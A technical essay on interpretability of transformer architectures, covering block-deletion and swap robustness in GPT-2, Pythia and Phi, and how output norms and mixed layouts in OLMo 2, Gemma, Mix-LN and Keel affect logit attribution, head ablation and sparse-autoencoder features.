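In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) compared the four GPT-2 sizes with four Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model they either deleted one block, so that the stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring blocks. They ran each altered model on a million tokens from the Pile and compared its predictions with the intact model's, without looking for a particular computation.

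Pythia and GPT-2 models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy after a middle block was deleted or two middle blocks were swapped, and swapping did less damage than deleting. Deleting or moving the first block was catastrophic in both families. Swapping the last two blocks was catastrophic in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. GPT-2 was also more robust overall.

Lad and colleagues regard the first block as an extension of the embedding, especially in Pythia, where the first MLP receives information only from the current token. They suggest two reasons why deleting this block damages the model. The likelier one is that the later blocks then receive vectors unlike any they received in training. The other, that the rest of the network loses access to the immediate context, seems too strong, since attention in the second block can still use earlier tokens. GPT-2 fails in the same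 way although its first MLP does receive context, so the failure doesn't depend on the layout.

They suggest two reasons why GPT-2 is more robust. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. It also has fewer parameters per block. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are about the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks and Pythia has 24, so deleting a block removes roughly twice as many parameters from Pythia.

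The layout could contribute to the difference in swaps. Swapping two neighbouring blocks, A and B, reverses four connections in either layout, from each module of A to each module of B. A sequential pair also has two connections that the swap preserves, from A's attention to A's MLP and from B's attention to B's MLP. Parallel blocks have no such internal connections, so the swap reverses every connection in the pair. Whether this matters depends on how much the model uses the connections inside blocks, and Mudarisov and colleagues' conversions of GPT-2 Large suggest that many blocks hardly use them.

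Deleting a block removes three quarters of the sublayer routes in a sequential model and two thirds in a parallel one. Based on route counts, a parallel model should degrade less, but Pythia, which is parallel, degrades more.

### What the modules write after a swap

Lad and colleagues also compared the outputs of individual modules before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. One of their measures, index similarity, compares a moved module's output with that of the module it replaced. In roughly the first half of both networks, the output of an MLP moved one block earlier was more like that of the MLP it replaced than its own usual output. The effect was stronger in Pythia, which they attribute to its having fewer blocks.

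Part of that difference may come from the measurement. Let x be the stream before the two blocks. In Pythia, the moved MLP reads x after the swap, as the MLP it replaced did in the normal run, so both MLPs get the same input. In GPT-2, the original MLP read x plus the attention write of block A, but the moved MLP reads x plus the attention write of block B. Pythia could therefore score higher even if the MLPs themselves were equally similar in both models. Feeding both of GPT-2's MLPs the same saved vector would remove this problem.

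This complication doesn't affect attention, because a block's attention reads the block's input in both layouts. The models also differed more in their attention results. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, neighbouring attention modules wrote increasingly similar vectors, so they looked redundant. In Pythia 1.4B, the outputs of neighbouring modules became nearly orthogonal, and each module's output changed more when the module was moved. Lad and colleagues again suggest the number of blocks as the explanation. Comparing Pythia 1.4B with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 sequential blocks, would test this better, though GPT-2 Medium has far fewer parameters.

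### Phi also has parallel blocks

Lad and colleagues' paper includes a third family, Microsoft's Phi models, which they wrongly describe as sequential, like GPT-2. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1 as having attention and MLP layers "in parallel configuration", like PaLM and GPT-NeoX, and *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 has exactly the same architecture. In Microsoft's C# version of Phi-2, the layer code (*Module\Phi2DecoderLayer.cs*) applies one LayerNorm, passes the result to both attention and the MLP, and adds both outputs to the block's input.

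The study therefore compares one sequential family, GPT-2, with two parallel ones, Pythia and Phi. With the logit lens, Lad and colleagues found that intermediate predictions approached the final one more steeply and smoothly in GPT-2 and Phi than in Pythia. Parallel blocks can't be a sufficient explanation for this difference, because Phi has them too. They seemed a possible explanation only because the study grouped Phi with the sequential models.

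They also counted prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them. In Phi models, these make up nearly 15% and 25% of the neurons in a layer, respectively. That is five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times the density in Pythia. Although Phi and Pythia both use parallel blocks, they differ much more by this measure than Pythia and GPT-2 do. One plausible cause is Phi's training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic, textbook-like text.

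### Confounds

Data is only one of many things that vary along with the layout.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 48 sequential | 28 parallel | 24 parallel |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Training text | WebText | The Pile | The Pile, without duplicates |
| Tokeniser | GPT-2's | GPT-2's | GPT-NeoX-20B's |
| Position information | Vectors added to the stream | Rotary, inside attention | Rotary, inside attention |

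Some of these differences affect what the experiments measure. A different tokeniser can split a name into more or fewer pieces, which changes how much information attention has to gather before an MLP can recognise the subject. The input to GPT-2's first MLP also includes position vectors. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of dropout, block structure and depth.

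For this reason, we can learn more from a finding that holds in both GPT-2 and GPT-J than from one that holds in only one of them. GPT-J recalls facts through MLPs at the last subject token, which shows that recall can work without a connection from attention to the MLP in the same block. GPT-2 may still use that connection, because both models could show the same pattern over ten layers and still differ in which modules use which others' output. When the models differ, as in the behaviour of late attention, any of the differences listed in the table could be the cause.

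Training two models that differ only in block layout would remove most of these problems. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this and then examined the internals of both models. Kim and colleagues compared trained variants mainly by perplexity and speed, and Mudarisov and colleagues rewired models already trained with sequential blocks. Even a matched pair would need several random seeds per layout, since Mickus and Vázquez found large differences between translation models that differed only in their seed. Small models would be enough to start with. Induction heads should form in much the same way in both layouts. A difference is more likely on tasks where an MLP must combine information that attention has just fetched. If the parallel model has learned the same method, it should solve these tasks at least one block later.

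## OLMo 2, Gemma, Mix-LN and Keel: output norms and mixed layouts

GPT-2 and GPT-J normalise each sublayer's input, and BERT and Leela normalise the stream itself. OLMo 2 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. Gemma 2 and 3 normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, and two research designs, Mix-LN and Keel, combine post-norm with pre-norm. The algebra from the earlier sections covers all of these layouts, but the scales and gains appear in different places.

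### OLMo 2's stream and reads

Let f_n be the raw output of the nth module, s_n the RMS of that output, and Γ_n the gain of the output norm. OLMo 2 uses RMSNorm and has no biases, so its stream after N sublayers is exactly

x_N = x_0 + Γ_1 f_1/s_1 + Γ_2 f_2/s_2 + … + Γ_N f_N/s_N

Each module's write to the residual stream has its own scale, and nothing rescales it afterwards. If we treat each write as one vector, direct logit attribution and the logit lens work as they do in GPT-2, and we only need to freeze the final norm's scale.

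The MLPs read the residual stream without rescaling it, so a neuron with input weights u receives u·x_0 + u·w_1 + u·w_2 + …, where w_n is the nth write. If we delete one write and hold the others fixed, the neuron's input changes by exactly the deleted term. In GPT-2, the deletion would also change σ and so rescale every other term.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives two versions of the MLP step. In the architecture overview, the MLP takes x, the block's input, which would make this a parallel block. In a later comparison with the previous OLMo, it takes h, the residual stream after attention. The second version is probably right, because the comparison is about where the norms go and the older model's MLP also takes h.

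OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the input to its attention and MLP layers, so the length of a stream vector affects their raw outputs, unlike in GPT-2. A head's raw output at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, so an x_j that is twice as long contributes twice as much for the same attention weight. Pre-norm would remove this effect by dividing each x_j by its own scale. The MLPs use SwiGLU, in which a smooth switch controls each neuron, and a longer input makes the switch more abrupt. Doubling the stream can therefore change the direction of an MLP's output.

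### Norms on queries and keys

Attention scores are an exception to the simple reads. OLMo 2 applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys after multiplying by W_Q and W_K, which keeps the scores from growing with the stream. Leaving aside rotary embeddings, the score between positions i and j is proportional to

(1/(r_i t_j)) x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ Γ_Q Γ_K W_K x_j

where r_i is the RMS of the query before normalisation, t_j is that of the key, and Γ_Q and Γ_K are the two gains. Q- and K-composition scores should therefore use W_Qᵀ Γ_Q Γ_K W_K in place of W_QK.

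These norms divide by the size of the output of W_Q or W_K, not by the size of the stream. Suppose an earlier sublayer writes a vector that a head's W_K maps to zero. In pre-norm, doubling that vector lengthens the stream and so shrinks the head's key, but if the norm acts on each head's key separately, the key doesn't change.

The norm may also cover all heads at once. *SwiftQK* (2026), a paper on running such models across several chips, distinguishes a headwise version, with one scale per head, from a layerwise version, with one scale for all heads' queries and another for all their keys. In a layerwise model, one head's scores depend on the size of the other heads' queries and keys, so anyone studying a single head should check the code to see which version the model uses.

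The OLMo team found that neither the output norm nor the query and key norms gave good results alone. Together they cut the share of training steps with extreme gradient spikes from 0.108% to 0.069%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Peri-LN* that norms on queries and keys serve the same role as pre-norm's input norm. That seems right for attention patterns, but OLMo 2's values and MLPs still read the raw stream.

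### Heads that share a scale

An attention module's raw output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the output norm divides this sum by one number per position. With that number frozen, head h contributes

Σ_j (A^h_ij / s_i) Γ W_OV^h x_j

where s_i is the scale at the receiving position. The heads' contributions add up exactly to the module's write, but only if we include s_i and Γ.

Deleting one head changes s_i, which rescales all the others. Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are at right angles and have RMS 3 and 4. Their sum has RMS 5, so after the norm they contribute vectors of size 0.6 and 0.8. If we delete the larger one, the other head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1. The module still writes a vector of size 1, as it would with any number of heads left.

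When a layer has many heads, deleting one makes each of the others grow only slightly, but the effects add up. OLMo 2 7B has 32 heads per layer. If their outputs are equally long and at right angles to each other, deleting one makes the other 31 grow by 1.6%. If all 32 also contribute equally to some logit, this growth restores almost exactly half of what the deleted head contributed. The final norm causes the same self-repair in GPT-2, but in OLMo 2 it happens inside a single layer and doesn't rescale the rest of the stream.

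There are two ways to ablate a head. Removing its output before the norm shows what the layer would write without the head. Removing its contribution after the norm, with the scale frozen, shows what later layers lose when that vector is missing and the other heads' contributions are unchanged. For a whole module, the two ablations give the same result because RMSNorm maps zero to zero.

Neurons in the same OLMo 2 MLP also share a scale. In GPT-2, a confidence neuron lowers the model's confidence by lengthening the residual stream vector. An OLMo 2 neuron can't make the vector its MLP adds to the stream much longer, but it can take up a larger share of that vector and so shrink the other neurons' contributions.

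### Gemma: a norm on each side

Gemma computes x + Norm(F(Norm(x))), a layout Kim and colleagues named Peri-LN. Its residual stream is again a plain sum, but each sublayer has two scales, one on its input and one on its output. We can compare it with OLMo 2 in the same two-layer attention-only model, without gains and with frozen attention patterns. D_1 and D_2 are the read norms, E_1 and E_2 are the output norms, and D_f is the final norm.

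| Path | OLMo 2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | D_f | D_f |
| First layer only | D_f E_1 H_1 | D_f E_1 H_1 D_1 |
| Second layer only | D_f E_2 H_2 | D_f E_2 H_2 D_2 |
| Both layers | D_f E_2 H_2 E_1 H_1 | D_f E_2 H_2 D_2 E_1 H_1 D_1 |

The D matrices next to a head contain scales at the positions the head reads from, and the E matrices contain scales at the position it writes to. An exact expansion of Gemma has to freeze both sets of scales, along with the final scale. Gemma 2 2B, with 26 blocks, has 105 of these scales at each position, and a pre-norm model of the same depth has 53.

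The gains are easier to handle than in post-norm. If sublayer m writes through W_O^m and a later sublayer n reads through W_I^n, the virtual weights are

OLMo 2: W_I^n Γ_m^out W_O^m

Gemma: W_I^n Γ_n^in Γ_m^out W_O^m

The only gains in the product are the writer's output gain and the reader's input gain, however many sublayers lie between them. For OLMo 2's queries and keys, the product also includes the gains Γ_Q and Γ_K. In BERT, it would include every gain along the way.

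To compute contributions, one can fold the output gain into the weights by replacing W_O with Γ^out W_O. The norm computes the RMS before it applies the gain, so taking the RMS of the folded output gives the wrong scale. Gemma 2 stores each gain as its difference from one, so the multiplier is 1 + γ, where γ is the number in the file.

Researchers have still studied circuits in Gemma despite these complications. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) includes Gemma 3 1B and 4B among its eight models. For each layer, it computes the scale from the complete attention output and applies that scale to each head separately. The heads' contributions then matched the layer's real output to within 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the decomposed model's logits matched the original's to within 6 × 10⁻⁴.

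*A Implies B* (2024) traced how Gemma 2 9B and 27B solve small logic problems. In the 27B model, heads in layers 20 and 22 that attend to the word "and" or "or" strongly affect two heads in layer 23, which affect the heads that decide the answer. If a method recomputes the normalization scales after changing a head, part of the measured effect can come from rescaling the outputs of other heads in the same layer.

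### Writes that can't be small

In GPT-2, a module with nothing useful to add can write almost nothing to the residual stream, but a module with an output norm can't easily do this. Kan and colleagues note that every normalised vector lies on the surface of an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the norm's learned parameters. The norm therefore scales a weak raw output up to full size, unless the output is so close to zero that the tiny constant under the square root dominates. To avoid affecting later layers, the module has to write in a direction they ignore.

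The output norm divides out s_n, the scale that shows how strongly a module responded to a token, so the write shows only the direction of the module's output. The length of the write is therefore a poor sign of whether the module is active on that token.

The fixed size also limits how fast the stream can grow. Kim and colleagues expect each sublayer to add about the same variance, so that variance grows roughly linearly with depth. Kan and colleagues prove only that it grows at most quadratically. The two claims are consistent, because variance grows linearly when equal-sized writes are at right angles to each other and quadratically when they all point the same way. The gains can still grow with depth, so later writes could be larger in these models too.

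Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds each. Peri-LN averaged 51.6 over five benchmarks at 400 million parameters, compared with 49.7 for pre-norm, and 56.6 compared with 53.7 at 1.5 billion. At 3.2 billion, three of the five pre-norm runs diverged and none of the Peri-LN runs did. OLMo 2's layout did about as well as Peri-LN, or slightly worse.

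Zheng and colleagues got a different result for SandwichNorm, a related design with extra norms. Their 125-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.4604 with SandwichNorm, slightly worse than the 3.4437 it reached with pre-norm. The benefit of output norms may therefore depend on model size or training settings such as the learning rate.

### Before or after the output norm

Many interpretability tools work on a module's output instead of the stream. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Google's Gemma Scope is a public collection of these autoencoders for Gemma 2. In Gemma, "the MLP's output" can mean the vector before or after the output norm, and only the vector after the norm is added to the stream.

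*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether the recorded outputs of Gemma 2's attention and MLP modules added up to the changes in the residual stream. The median relative error was 0.94 for outputs recorded before the output norms and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for those recorded after. The same code had worked on Qwen and Llama, which have no output norms.

The names in the code make this mistake easy. Gemma 2 calls the norm on attention's output `post_attention_layernorm`, but in Llama and Qwen that name refers to the MLP's read norm. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* recommends identifying Gemma's layout by checking for norms both before and after the MLP.

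For sparse features, the choice affects what each feature means. Suppose an autoencoder reads the raw MLP output f and approximates it as Σ_k a_k d_k, where a_k is the activation of feature k and d_k its direction. The stream then receives

Σ_k (a_k / s) Γ d_k

Feature k's direction in the stream is Γd_k, not d_k. Multiplying d_k directly by the unembedding matrix would give logits with the wrong relative sizes, because the gain scales some dimensions more than others. The scale s depends on all the features together.

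An autoencoder that reads after the norm needs neither correction, because its directions are already directions in the stream. But its inputs have been divided by s, so a feature can weaken when another part of the MLP's output grows, even if the neurons behind the feature respond as before.

The same choice arises for circuit-tracing tools that use transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. If the transcoder predicts the raw output, every link from one of its features to a later layer must include the norm's gain and frozen scale. If it predicts the normalised output, the links can omit both, but the transcoder must also learn the norm's division. One can check which output any tool uses, including Gemma Scope, by adding up the recorded outputs and comparing the total with the change in the stream.

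### Mix-LN: post-norm below, pre-norm above

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, describe Mix-LN as a hybrid that uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones. Its expansion has two parts. Suppose the switch comes after sublayer m of N. At that point the state has the same form as BERT's, with D_n for the gain of norm n divided by its scale and P_n for the product D_m ⋯ D_n. Above the switch, writes simply add up:

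final stream = P_1 x_0 + Σ_{n≤m} P_n w_n + Σ_{n>m} w_n + c

Here c collects the constants and subtracted means from the lower norms. Each lower write passes through the norms between it and the switch, and its coefficient doesn't change after that. The final norm, before the unembedding, divides everything by the same scale.

The toy estimate for BERT shows how much early contributions fade. With 24 sublayers, writes that each add 14% of the starting variance, and a switch after the sixth sublayer, the shares of the final variance are:

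| | Post-norm | Mix-LN | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| First write | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Last write | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Virtual weights depend on which side of the switch the two sublayers are on. Two upper sublayers follow the pre-norm formula, and two lower ones the post-norm formula. If sublayer k writes below the switch and sublayer n reads above it, the weights are

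W_I^n Γ_n Γ_m ⋯ Γ_k W_O^k

so the product includes every gain from the writer up to the switch and then only the reader's own.

The logit lens works as usual above the switch. Below it, one would run the remaining post-norms with their sublayers turned off, as Sandmann and colleagues did for Leela, but stop at the switch. Deleting a lower write changes the proportions of the other lower writes, while deleting an upper one doesn't change the proportions of the remaining writes if the later ones stay fixed.

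Mix-LN doesn't seem to be as stable as pre-norm. Chen and Wei raised the learning rate until training diverged. With 64 sublayers, Mix-LN diverged at about a ninth of the highest rate at which pre-norm remained stable, and with 512 sublayers, at about a thirteenth.

### Keel: post-norm with a strong residual path

Chen and Wei's own design, Keel, normalises the stream after each addition, as post-norm does, but multiplies the residual path by a large constant and adds a norm on the read:

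x′ = Norm₁(αx + F(Norm₂(x))), with α = L

L is the total number of sublayers. The first block is an exception. Its attention sublayer has neither α nor the norm on the stream, and its MLP sublayer has no α. Norm₁'s gain changes the vector before it reaches Norm₂, so the two norms don't merge into one. Without gains, the second norm would be redundant, because x has already been through a norm.

As in DeepNorm, multiplying the residual path by α has the same effect as dividing the write by α. DeepNorm's α grows only with the fourth root of the depth, though, and Keel's grows with the depth itself. If a write has variance v and is uncorrelated with the state, each norm multiplies the older contents by

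α / √(α² + v)

For 24 sublayers with v = 1, no gains, and no special treatment of the first block, the coefficients in the final normalised state are:

| | Starting vector | First write | Last write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.71 |
| DeepNorm | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Keel | 0.98 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Pre-norm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In Keel, the first write fades only slightly more than the last. Apart from the gains, the stream of a Keel model with L sublayers is close to a pre-norm stream in which every write is L times smaller. Chen and Wei get the same fading factor by following gradients backwards through the residual path. Their estimate shrinks like 2^(−L/2) in plain post-norm and approaches one in Keel.

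The table assumes that writes keep a variance of one, but training can increase it. If the variance grew to L, the starting vector of a very deep Keel model would keep a coefficient of about 0.61. If the variance grew to L², Keel would dilute early contents as fast as plain post-norm. One would have to measure the scales of a trained model to know which case applies.

The gains remain a problem because Norm₁ applies them to the stream. As in BERT, computing virtual weights in Keel requires the product of all the gains between writer and reader, and Keel also requires the reader's Norm₂ gain. In a model with 1,000 sublayers, that product can include hundreds of gains.

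Keel was designed for deep networks, and Chen and Wei trained it with up to 1,024 sublayers, or 512 blocks. Its average benchmark score exceeded pre-norm's by 1.7 points at 64 sublayers, 3.8 at 512 and 3.0 at 1,024. In their longest run, on a trillion tokens with 512 sublayers and 3 billion parameters, Keel scored 62.5 and pre-norm 58.7. On GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were 60.9 and 51.0.

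Part of this advantage comes from the learning rate. In the longest run, Keel's learning rate was 50% higher than that of pre-norm, which became unstable at higher rates. In a separate comparison where both used the same low rate, Keel led by only one point. Chen and Wei also advise against using Keel when training data is scarce.

It is unclear whether anyone has traced circuits in a Mix-LN or Keel model. In their closest experiment, Chen and Wei removed one layer at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing early layers raised perplexity more in Keel than in pre-norm, which suggests that Keel makes more use of them, but the test doesn't show which heads or MLPs use one another's output. Activation patching would work on both Mix-LN and Keel, as it did on Leela.

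### Other post-norm work in 2026

Zheng and colleagues' GeoNorm also keeps the stream at a fixed length, but by rotating it instead of adding and then dividing. It takes the part v of a sublayer's output that is at right angles to x, and turns x towards v by an angle θ:

x′ = cos θ · x + |x| sin θ · v/|v|

Since v is the sublayer's output minus a multiple of x, the new state is still a weighted sum of the old state and the output. To expand a GeoNorm model, we would freeze two numbers per sublayer and position instead of one, but the rotation has no gains to track. GeoNorm beat pre-norm with a loss of 3.4040 in the test where SandwichNorm did slightly worse than pre-norm. DeepNorm also did worse.

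Whether a model's layers are trained together or added in stages may matter too. In *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (August 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues trained nine-layer models to imitate a larger one. Post-norm and pre-norm practically tied when all layers trained together, but post-norm's loss was 0.033 lower when the researchers added layers in stages, though with only one random seed.
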